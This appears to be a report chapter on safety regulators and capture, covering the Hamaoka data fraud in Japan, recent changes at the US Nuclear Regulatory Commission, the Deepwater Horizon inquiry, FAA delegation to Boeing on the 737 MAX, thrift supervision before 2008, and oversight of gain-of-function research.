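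Chubu told the NRA that it had estimated how strongly the ground might shake at its Hamaoka plant by simulating 20 earthquake waves and picking the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that staff had instead picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. Suppose honest simulations averaged 100 on some scale of strength. An engineer who preferred 80 could choose a wave of 80, then keep running simulations until he had 19 more that averaged about 80. The NRA would see 20 results with the chosen wave close to their average, and nothing in the file would look wrong.

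The NRA had been reviewing the plant since 2014, and Chubu had been selecting its data since 2018 or earlier. The Straits Times' *Japan's nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud* (2026) reports that the NRA learned of the problem only through an outside tip in February 2025. The Associated Press' *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026) reports that the NRA investigated, confirmed the falsification and stopped the review in January 2026, although the government wanted more restarts. The NRA also sent inspectors to the company's headquarters. In September, outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Chubu withdrew its application, its president and chairman resigned, and in November the company submitted an improvement plan.

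Under the old system, an inspector who had worked on TEPCO's reactors told the government in 2000 that the company had falsified safety records. Officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of the falsification until 2002. The comparison is rough, but the NRA handled its informant's tip much better. However, it had spent years examining Hamaoka without finding the fraud, which shows that it still depended on operators' data after gaining independence from METI. To catch this kind of selection, it would have needed every simulation Hamaoka's operator ran, or the means to run its own.

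METI has also recovered some influence. In 2023 the Diet moved the rule on how long reactors may operate from the NRA's law to one that METI administers. The NRA still judges whether an old reactor is safe, but METI, which promotes nuclear power, now decides whether the reactor may run past the normal limit.

### The case that the NRC became too strict

In the United States, by contrast, much of the industry argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is too strict. The scientific part of the argument concerns the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that operators must stay under the NRC's fixed dose limits and also keep reducing doses to levels "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle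 called ALARA.

Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) draws on a report from Idaho National Laboratory to argue that companies spend heavily to remove harmless doses of radiation. The NRC limits the public's exposure from a licensed site to 100 millirems a year. The average American receives about 620 millirems a year from natural sources and medical scans, and a person living within a few miles of a nuclear plant receives about 0.1 from the plant. The Idaho researchers concluded that studies had generally not shown harm from doses below 10,000 millirems received slowly. They recommended a public limit of 500 millirems and argued that looser rules would make nuclear power much more competitive.

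In 2021, the NRC rejected three petitions, filed in 2015, that made a similar case against the linear no-threshold model. According to The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*, the agency found no convincing evidence of a safe threshold and noted that the main scientific advisory bodies still supported the model.

Neither side can easily settle this with data, because about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point. Suppose 10,000 millirems raises that figure to 41%. Researchers would need about 38,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. For 1,000 millirems, the model predicts a rise to only 40.1%, and they would need about 3.8 million people in each group. A study that finds no harm at low doses is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

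The tiny doses near plants are also ambiguous. They could show that ALARA is unnecessary or that it works.

ALARA is about as old as the NRC itself, so it counts as drift only if its use became stricter over time. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Texas Public Radio that the principle was a fair idea but had in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). Like drug reviewers at the FDA, NRC officials have more reason to fear approving too much than too little.

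The evidence on delay is stronger. Stein reports that since 2019 the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals. Their internal standard is 18 to 60 days, and they met it only 20% of the time. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the recent reforms, says that the NRC expected a boom in applications in 2007 and grew to about 4,000 staff, but still needed nearly four years to license two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia.

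The NRC can be slow without being too strict, however. One rule, which the industry wanted, would have adapted emergency planning to smaller reactors. It waited more than 18 months for the commissioners' votes. Another, on cyber security, waited for years until the NRC withdrew it in 2025. Stein blames some of the delay on commissioners withholding votes for political reasons, which can block a tighter rule as easily as a looser one.

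Licensing also does not fully explain the lack of new plants. Companies abandoned most of the projects from that boom, in some cases after obtaining a licence. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, Camacho (2026) reports that Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, blames cheap natural gas and a shortage of finance.

### Changes at the NRC since 2024

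Congress told the NRC to revise its mission before the president acted. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the change so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The agency adopted a new mission statement in January 2025. The NRC (2026) says the statement reaffirmed its focus on safety and security while recognising its role in enabling nuclear technology.

This gives staff a second aim that is much easier to measure than safety, which makes goal displacement more likely. It does not restore the AEC's dual mandate, because the NRC does not run a programme to develop reactors.

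President Trump went further. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House. The NRC now publishes such a draft only after a White House office approves it, and the president settles any disagreement. On 23 May he signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to decide on reactor licences within 18 months. Industry executives attended the signing. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported that one of them, Joe Dominguez of Constellation, the largest operator of American nuclear plants, complained of having to answer "silly questions".

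Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson called the dismissal illegal, since the Atomic Energy Act lets a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted looser safety standards, announced her resignation in July. She cited family reasons, but two people told Camacho that she had resigned either in protest or because she expected to be fired.

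The Energy Department gained influence over the NRC at the same time. Its officials joined a committee that steers the NRC's reforms, and the NRC's new general counsel came from the department. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, testified that an Energy Department lawyer had said at a meeting that the NRC would "rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Energy and Defense departments had approved. Wright said he objected. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the lawyer had only proposed simultaneous reviews. Three current officials, also anonymous, said the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. Two Energy Department officials denied that the administration's representative at the NRC had told commissioners how to vote on specific items.

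The NRC's staff fell by about 16%, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported by Freedom Bunker. About 740 people left and 270 joined. Nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations, and the agency dismissed four people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

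The NRC has been rewriting its rules. The main changes by late 2026 concern radiation, designs that other departments have tested, and outside checks on licensing.

In March the NRC finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, which removed the requirement to keep public doses as low as reasonably achievable, or ALARA (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). In July it proposed to drop ALARA altogether. Dose limits would stay, but operators would need stricter precautions only as doses approached them (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). Some workers could also receive higher doses in special circumstances. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and then telling everyone to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Lyman replied that without ALARA, companies would lose their incentive to keep protecting workers and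 the public as well as they do now.

In October the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies reuse data from reactors tested by the Energy and Defense departments. Applicants must still identify how their commercial design differs from the tested one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Guidance on using the rule followed on 23 November.

The NRC has also shortened the process for outsiders to challenge a licence. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings on such challenges and no longer requires NRC staff to provide a hearing file. Two weeks later the agency moved to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews reactor safety separately from the staff. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets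 a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the panel would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. It would also lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

### Regained control or overdue correction?

Critics see the promoter of nuclear power taking back control of its regulator. Each change may be defensible, but together they leave few people at the NRC who can safely disagree with the administration. A commissioner who resists may lose his job, as Hanson did. White House staff can alter a draft before the public knows it exists. The Energy Department dropped ALARA in January 2026, partly to advance its talks with the NRC on relaxing radiation standards, and six months later the NRC proposed dropping it too.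 Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Camacho that an agency is not independent when others tell it how to do its work.

The critics can also cite Japan, where NISA answered to the ministry that wanted more nuclear power and came to avoid asking for expensive precautions. In the United States, the NRC is losing experienced staff and narrowing outside checks while companies submit unfamiliar designs. If its reviewers miss a flaw in one of these designs, the reactor may run for decades before anyone finds it.

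Defenders reply that elected officials are doing their job. How much a country should spend to reduce a small risk is a political question, and engineers have no special right to answer it. Excessive caution can also harm people, since a reactor that nobody builds may leave a coal or gas plant running. Congress demanded reform of the NRC in 2019 and again in 2024, yet the commissioners still took most of a year, on average, to complete a vote. Defenders say that a president who leaves the agency alone in these circumstances is neglecting his duty.

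They add that the NRC was never fully independent. As Stein recounts, presidents have chosen commissioners to tighten rules, relax them or stop a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The White House has always approved the NRC's budget, and Congress once forced the agency to withdraw its policy on risks too small to regulate. In 2011, four commissioners complained that their chairman, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating staff. The Obama administration left him in place for months before he resigned under pressure.

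The best evidence for the NRC's defenders is its decision to keep the linear no-threshold model, apparently against the White House's wishes. Executive Order 14300 told the agency to reconsider the model and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC kept it because it found no scientific support for a safe threshold, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). A captured or fully obedient agency would probably have dropped the model. But keeping it also makes the new rule easier to defend in court, according to the same article, so the NRC may have been more concerned with legal challenges than with resisting the president.

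Other evidence for the defenders is weaker. The NRC approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months instead of the 36 it had once estimated, but speed does not show how carefully the staff worked. Most of the people GAO consulted said they were not worried about safety or delays, but some of them were NRC officials judging their own agency, and GAO thought it was too soon to assess the reforms' effects. Some reform had also begun before the order. National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) notes that a rule cutting environmental paperwork, which took effect in April 2026, was proposed in July 2024.

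White House control has not always made the agency faster. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still under White House review in February 2026. Judi Greenwald, who heads a think tank that supports new reactors, complained that the review added delay while outside experts had less chance to comment.

Stein's argument also partly supports the critics. He accepts political influence over the commissioners because the NRC has other layers of protection below them, and he calls the independence of its staff and advisory committee essential. By his reasoning, the loss of experienced staff and the narrowing of the committee are more worrying than Hanson's dismissal.

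Coalitional drift describes these events better than capture does. The industry wanted many of the changes, but so did the president and the energy secretary, and it is hard to say how much firms' lobbying contributed. The ADVANCE Act is not drift in the relevant sense, because Congress changed the agency's purpose openly and by law. Private pressure from the Energy Department does count as drift, because Congress created the NRC to keep the promoters of nuclear power away from safety decisions and has not repealed that choice.

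### What separation can achieve

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether separating the promotion of nuclear power from safety regulation makes reactors safer. The AEC combined the two for 20 years without a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, while a reactor regulated by the NRC partially melted down within five years of the agency's creation. Japan's reactors also face a tsunami risk that most American plants do not, so the two countries' records are hard to compare.

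The documents are more informative and suggest that separation affects how a regulator responds to bad news. NISA knew that Fukushima Daiichi lacked reinforcements and let TEPCO postpone them, whereas the NRA stopped the Hamaoka review once it had confirmed the fraud. But separation did not help the NRA discover the fraud, and in the United States it did not prevent the AEC's outlook from surviving at the NRC. The American case also shows that an agency can remain legally separate while the promoting department gains influence over its staff and rules.

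NISA's request for a report justifying inaction became public only because a disaster led the Diet to create a commission that could demand the evidence. An institution that guards against a danger that has never occurred may never have its files examined.

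## Inquiries into offshore drilling, aircraft certification and bank supervision

Official inquiries after three American disasters examined agencies with different weaknesses. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected money from the offshore drilling whose safety it regulated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let employees of aircraft manufacturers approve much of their employers' work. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from savings banks that could choose another regulator. None of the three agencies guarded against an extreme risk, but the inquiries obtained records of how officials behaved while the danger was still growing.

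### Oil revenue and drilling safety

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. Its staff, about 1,600 by 2010, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the rigs. The revenue came to about $10 billion a year, according to E&E News (2008). On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months.

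The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, appointed by President Obama, concluded in its *Final Report* (2011) that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its safety duties (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). Presidents and legislators of both parties wanted the revenue from drilling, and a late lease sale was easier to notice than a prevented accident.

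MMS was also short of people and expertise. In the Gulf, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 production facilities. Oil companies paid engineers far more than the agency could. The agency based many of its rules on standards written by the industry's association. When BP asked to place the final cement plug in its well unusually deep, an MMS official approved the change within about 90 minutes. The crew later misread a pressure test that indicated the well was leaking. MMS had no rule requiring that test or specifying how to interpret it.

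The evidence on the agency's culture comes mainly from Interior's Inspector General, an internal watchdog. In 2008, Devaney reported on more than a dozen current and former staff in *OIG Investigations of MMS Employees*. Most of the misconduct took place in a unit of about 50 people that accepted oil and gas from companies instead of cash royalties. Nearly a third of the unit had socialised with the companies and taken gifts, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. These employees handled revenue and did not inspect rigs, but the scandal became the best-known fact about MMS.

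A second report, Kendall's *Investigative Report* (2010), is more relevant to safety. It described gifts from oil and gas companies to staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, including inspectors. Photographs showed two of them at a football game with a manager from a company working in the Gulf. Asked about the pictures, the district manager replied, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." He said almost all his inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, according to Government Executive's *MMS employees in Louisiana admit accepting gifts from oil and gas companies* (2010). His account is close to a textbook description of cultural capture. But Kendall noted that all the conduct took place before 2007, and a different office, in New Orleans, approved the permits for BP's well.

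The three weaknesses reinforced one another. An agency with too few specialists has to rely on the industry's knowledge, and inspectors who consider oil workers part of their own community will see little danger in doing so. Their superiors had little reason to object while lease sales brought in revenue.

Christopher Carrigan argues instead, in *Reform in Real Time*, that MMS did what the country wanted. He found that 22 of the 77 congressional hearings at which its staff testified between 1982 and 1995 dealt substantially with regulation. Between 1996 and 2009, one of 41 did, and it mostly concerned drilling on land. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Polls also showed that Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by nearly four to one in 1990, but preferred growth by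 15 percentage points by early 2010.

Carrigan's evidence makes it hard to blame the oil industry alone, and it weakens the case for capture if capture is judged against what voters and their representatives wanted. It does not show that they had accepted the risk of a blowout, because the polls asked about the environment in general. The public also had little reason to think about blowouts. American offshore operations had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, and BP's well released some 40 times as much in three months. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama had said that modern rigs generally don't cause spills. Voters, the president and the regulator had all concluded from the years of small spills that a large one was unlikely.

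### The division of MMS and its partial reversal

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. He formally abolished it a month later, according to the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. By late 2011 three bodies had replaced it. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) issued leases, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) inspected rigs, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the money.

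The commission wanted stronger protection than this and proposed an independent safety agency inside Interior, whose head would serve a fixed term. It also proposed to fund oversight with fees on new and existing oil leases, according to ARCUS. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, later found that the new structure and rules still did not go far enough (ISHN, *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf*). Carrigan calls the break-up largely symbolic, because staff in the three successor bodies kept working together much as before. Reformers had debated the agency's structure for years before the spill, but they wanted to combine its functions because they were worried about uncollected royalties.

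Only part of the division remains in 2026. The Interior Department announced in April that it would reunite leasing and safety, and on 10 July Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which put one director in charge of both. The revenue office is still separate. Burgum cited duplicated managers and computer systems as reasons for the merger. He kept existing safety rules in force and gave the new director a year to report on improvements to inspections. But the order also lists advancing the Trump administration's "energy dominance" agenda among the merger's purposes.

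Burgum was only partly right to argue that reviews of the disaster had traced its root causes mainly to failures by companies, not to the organisation of MMS. The presidential commission blamed BP and its contractors for the immediate mistakes, but it called the root causes systemic and warned that a similar accident could happen again without reform of both the industry and the government.

The offshore industry's association welcomed the merger, saying that two overlapping agencies could cause inconsistencies and delays (AP, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026). Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, denied that oil companies were behind it and said officials had discussed reunification since 2011 (Holland & Knight, *In the Headlines*, 2026). Environmental groups called it a return to the old agency. Former investigators of the 2010 failures warned of trouble for safety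 oversight (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Two days before Burgum signed, senior Democrats had asked Congress's auditor to investigate the plan (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

If Carrigan is right that the division changed little, reversing it may not matter much either. Staffing could matter more. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that both bureaus had lost scores of employees before the merger, and that the new agency faces proposed budget cuts while its duties grow. The separation was also legally easy to undo. Salazar had divided leasing from safety with a departmental order, and 15 years later his successor needed only another order to reunite them.

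### Manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft

For decades, American law has allowed the FAA to appoint private engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, to check aircraft designs on its behalf. The agency says it delegates more than 90% of certification work.

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new aircraft design first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply. It then submits certification plans, which explain how tests and calculations will show that the design meets each rule. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate to the company. For delegated plans, company engineers do the tests and other company employees, acting for the FAA, decide whether the results comply. The FAA issues the design certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can delegate the inspection for that too.

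The FAA used to appoint each of these representatives and deal with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing a broader licence, called an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company choose its own representatives. They reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software acted on a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

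The Transportation Department's Inspector General reconstructed the certification in reports from 2020 and 2021. The FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system. In 2016 it changed the software so that it could move the tail much further and act at low speeds. The FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but the engineers who certified key systems and the officials who decided on pilot training told investigators that they did not. The FAA did not fully know how Boeing had assessed the danger until after the first crash.

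In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee published its own report, based on about 600,000 pages of records. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew of the test but did not tell the agency. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to the software, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

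In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey took place two years before the first crash, so hindsight could not have influenced the answers. The committee also described two disputes in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

The record supports two mechanisms, information capture and conflict of interest. The FAA's engineers relied on Boeing to tell them which changes mattered. Boeing's representatives had the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, but a more acute one, because the company they judged also controlled their careers. Congress had encouraged the arrangement through a law, signed 24 days before the first crash, that directed the FAA to let authorised companies use their delegated powers more fully.

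Congress tightened the rules on aircraft certification with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Companies must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each representative individually and assign its own specialists to advise them. It may not delegate judgements about a new critical feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also bans interference with representatives and forbids the FAA to reward its staff for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

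Under one provision of the law, aircraft without modern cockpit alerts could not be certified after December 2022. This would have applied to two versions of the MAX that were not yet certified, but Congress exempted them that month on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and there was no record of the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed. The FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and its own inspectors had cleared this aircraft ten weeks before the accident, so delegated certification was probably not to blame.

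The FAA capped production of the MAX and sent more inspectors to the factories. Its head told the Senate that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's representatives could still face retaliation. In May 2025, however, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. On 12 September it proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve an aircraft that the representative had found non-compliant. Two weeks later it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Researchers could now compare the two groups' findings on similar aircraft, as bank researchers did with alternating state and federal examiners.

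Defenders of delegation point out that flying became much safer under it. By the FAA's count, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before the MAX crashes. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the FAA would struggle to find that many people who understand current designs. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the system was effective and recommended improving it rather than replacing it.

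The argument about staff is strong, and nobody has offered a practical way to do without delegation. Flying has been very safe under delegation, but the accident record can't show how much delegation is safe. Better engines, collision alarms and pilot training also reduced deaths, and companies could choose their own representatives only from 2009. Older aircraft also make most of the flights, so the average accident rate doesn't reflect the risk of a new design.

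### Banks that chose their regulator

Congress created the OTS in 1989, after hundreds of thrifts (savings banks that mainly made home loans) had failed under its predecessor. The OTS received no money from Congress and paid its staff from fees on the thrifts it supervised, with larger thrifts paying more. A thrift could leave OTS supervision by converting to another kind of bank, and other banks could join by becoming thrifts.

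In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash of 2008, said that letting financial firms choose their regulators had led to "a race to the weakest supervisor". Its clearest example was Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender. In March 2007 Countrywide converted its national bank into a thrift, which moved its supervision from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The fees it had paid to the OCC then went to the OTS.

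Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied between 12% and 15% of the revenue of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). In a 2008 email, the agency's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". The bank failed that September with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

The Inspectors General of the Treasury and the FDIC examined the Office of Thrift Supervision's (OTS) supervision of Washington Mutual in a joint report in 2010. OTS examiners criticised the bank's lending and risk management year after year, but their superiors did not force it to correct the problems. The OTS kept the bank's rating at 2, meaning fundamentally sound, until February 2008. Staff said it was hard to be severe with a bank that was making money.

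In the summer of 2008, the FDIC, which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, wanted the bank to have a worse rating, and the OTS resisted for weeks. Both agencies were assessing the same bank at the same time, so differences between banks can't explain the dispute. But they had different incentives, because the OTS would lose fees if Washington Mutual left its supervision, while the FDIC would have to pay depositors if the bank collapsed.

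At IndyMac, another large thrift, an OTS official helped to hide a capital shortfall. The Treasury's Inspector General found that in May 2008 the head of the OTS's western region let IndyMac count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank in the top capital category, so it could go on taking deposits through brokers without special permission. IndyMac failed in July, and the failure was then estimated to cost the insurance fund $10.7 billion. Investigators found similar backdating at several other thrifts.

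The records do not prove that officials went easy on banks to keep their fees. OTS leaders denied it, and they also sincerely believed in light regulation. In 2003 an earlier director posed for photographers with a chainsaw over a stack of regulations. But a belief in light regulation and a dependence on fees can reinforce each other. If banks leave strict supervisors for lenient ones, a lenient agency will grow even if nobody there thinks about fees.

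Banks under other regulators also got into serious trouble. Citigroup, whose main bank the OCC supervised, needed several government rescues. Choice of regulator therefore can't explain the whole crisis, though it helps explain why Countrywide switched regulators when it did.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the agency closed in October 2011. Most of its work passed to the OCC, which is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises. American banks can still choose between a state and a federal charter, but the law now restricts charter changes by banks under enforcement orders.

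### How far to trust an inquiry

Inquiries revealed Boeing's survey of its representatives and the OTS director's email, but not every inquiry can demand such evidence. The financial crisis commission could compel witnesses to testify, whereas the Deepwater Horizon commission could not, because the Senate blocked a bill to give it that power.

Investigators also have interests of their own. The Republican-controlled House Natural Resources Committee questioned whether Mary Kendall, who signed the Lake Charles report, could hold the Interior Department to account while seeking nomination as its permanent Inspector General. Democratic staff wrote the House report on the MAX. The financial crisis commission split six to four along party lines, and three of the dissenters argued that the majority gave too much weight to American regulation, since housing bubbles had also burst in European countries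 with different rules. The inquiries into the Fukushima accident also disagreed. Documents that all sides accept are therefore better evidence than any commission's conclusions.

Hindsight affects which documents look important. A ten-second delay in a simulator seems decisive to a reader who knows about the crashes, but certifying an airliner produces a vast number of test results, and many worrying ones prove harmless. To show that ignoring this warning was unreasonable, an inquiry would have to count the ignored warnings that proved harmless, which investigators rarely do. Diane Vaughan spent years on the Challenger records partly to recover how the evidence had looked to engineers before the launch.

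Forecasts that officials made at the time avoid the problem of hindsight. After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime of several decades. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis, but the estimate alone is reason to ask whether the FAA should have accepted that risk.

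An inquiry's findings are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 200 safety agencies suffer a disaster, and that inquiries find close ties to industry at 8 of the 10. Whether those ties matter depends on the 190 agencies that nobody investigated:

| Agencies without a disaster that have close ties | Disasters among agencies with close ties | Disasters among agencies without them |
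|---|---|---|
| 152 of 190 (80%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| 38 of 190 (20%) | 8 of 46 (17%) | 2 of 154 (1.3%) |

In the first case, the ties make no difference. In the second, agencies with ties are about 13 times as likely to suffer a disaster as agencies without them, yet the ten inquiries would read the same in both cases.

Comparison with an agency that has a clean record can also mislead. After the Gulf spill, Resources' *Managing Environmental Health and Safety Risks* compared MMS with the FAA and the Environmental Protection Agency to find ways of improving offshore regulation. The FAA's accident record made it a sensible choice, but it had already authorized Boeing to choose its own representatives, and work on the MAX began the following year.

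Most inquiries come too late to help with extreme risks, but the door-panel case is an exception. Nobody died, yet investigators spent 17 months on it and published findings on both the manufacturer and the regulator. A laboratory leak that infected nobody could be investigated in the same way if someone reported it. Reporting is more likely in aviation because passengers can witness a failure, as 171 did when they saw the hole in this aircraft.

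## Biosecurity oversight, international agencies and offices for future generations

A laboratory leak that harms nobody often leaves no public record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), US reporting requirements depend on the pathogen and the funding source, some incidents are recorded only by the institution itself, and there is no single repository for the rest.

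Very few institutions use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" (Sundaram and Mani, 2025, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*). The closest equivalents are the agencies that oversee research on dangerous pathogens, the international agencies for nuclear energy and health, and a few national offices that represent future generations.

### How research funders came to oversee pathogens

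In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, recounts how Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues asked other scientists to postpone some of these experiments, although no harm had yet occurred. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines, which became the basis of American regulation. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare. Sundaram asks whether the scientists were partly trying to forestall stricter rules from outside.

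The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar guidelines a condition of its grants. Most later rules on risky biological experiments have worked the same way, so they don't bind scientists who take no federal money. The main exception is a programme, based on laws passed in 2002, that registers every laboratory holding certain microbes and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

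The current dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of this research is harmless, but some experiments could help a dangerous pathogen spread or make it deadlier. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

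In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a review framework based on White House guidance from that January. NIH staff first decided whether a proposal could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. If so, they referred it to an HHS committee, which weighed the risks and benefits before NIH decided whether to fund it. HHS was the only federal department to set up such a process.

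Only a handful of projects reached the committee. There may have been few dangerous proposals, or NIH may have interpreted the threshold for referral narrowly. Congress's auditor found in 2023 that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Outsiders could not check either explanation, because HHS did not publish the committee's assessments or say how many proposals scientists withdrew after referral. HHS said confidentiality allowed reviewers to be candid.

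One grant shows how much depended on the funder's interpretation. With NIH money, the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance supported experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there put spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1, and found that the altered virus could infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered the work. Its defenders say that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. They may be right, but NIH was judging a project it had chosen to fund. (How COVID-19 began is a separate question, and still unsettled.)

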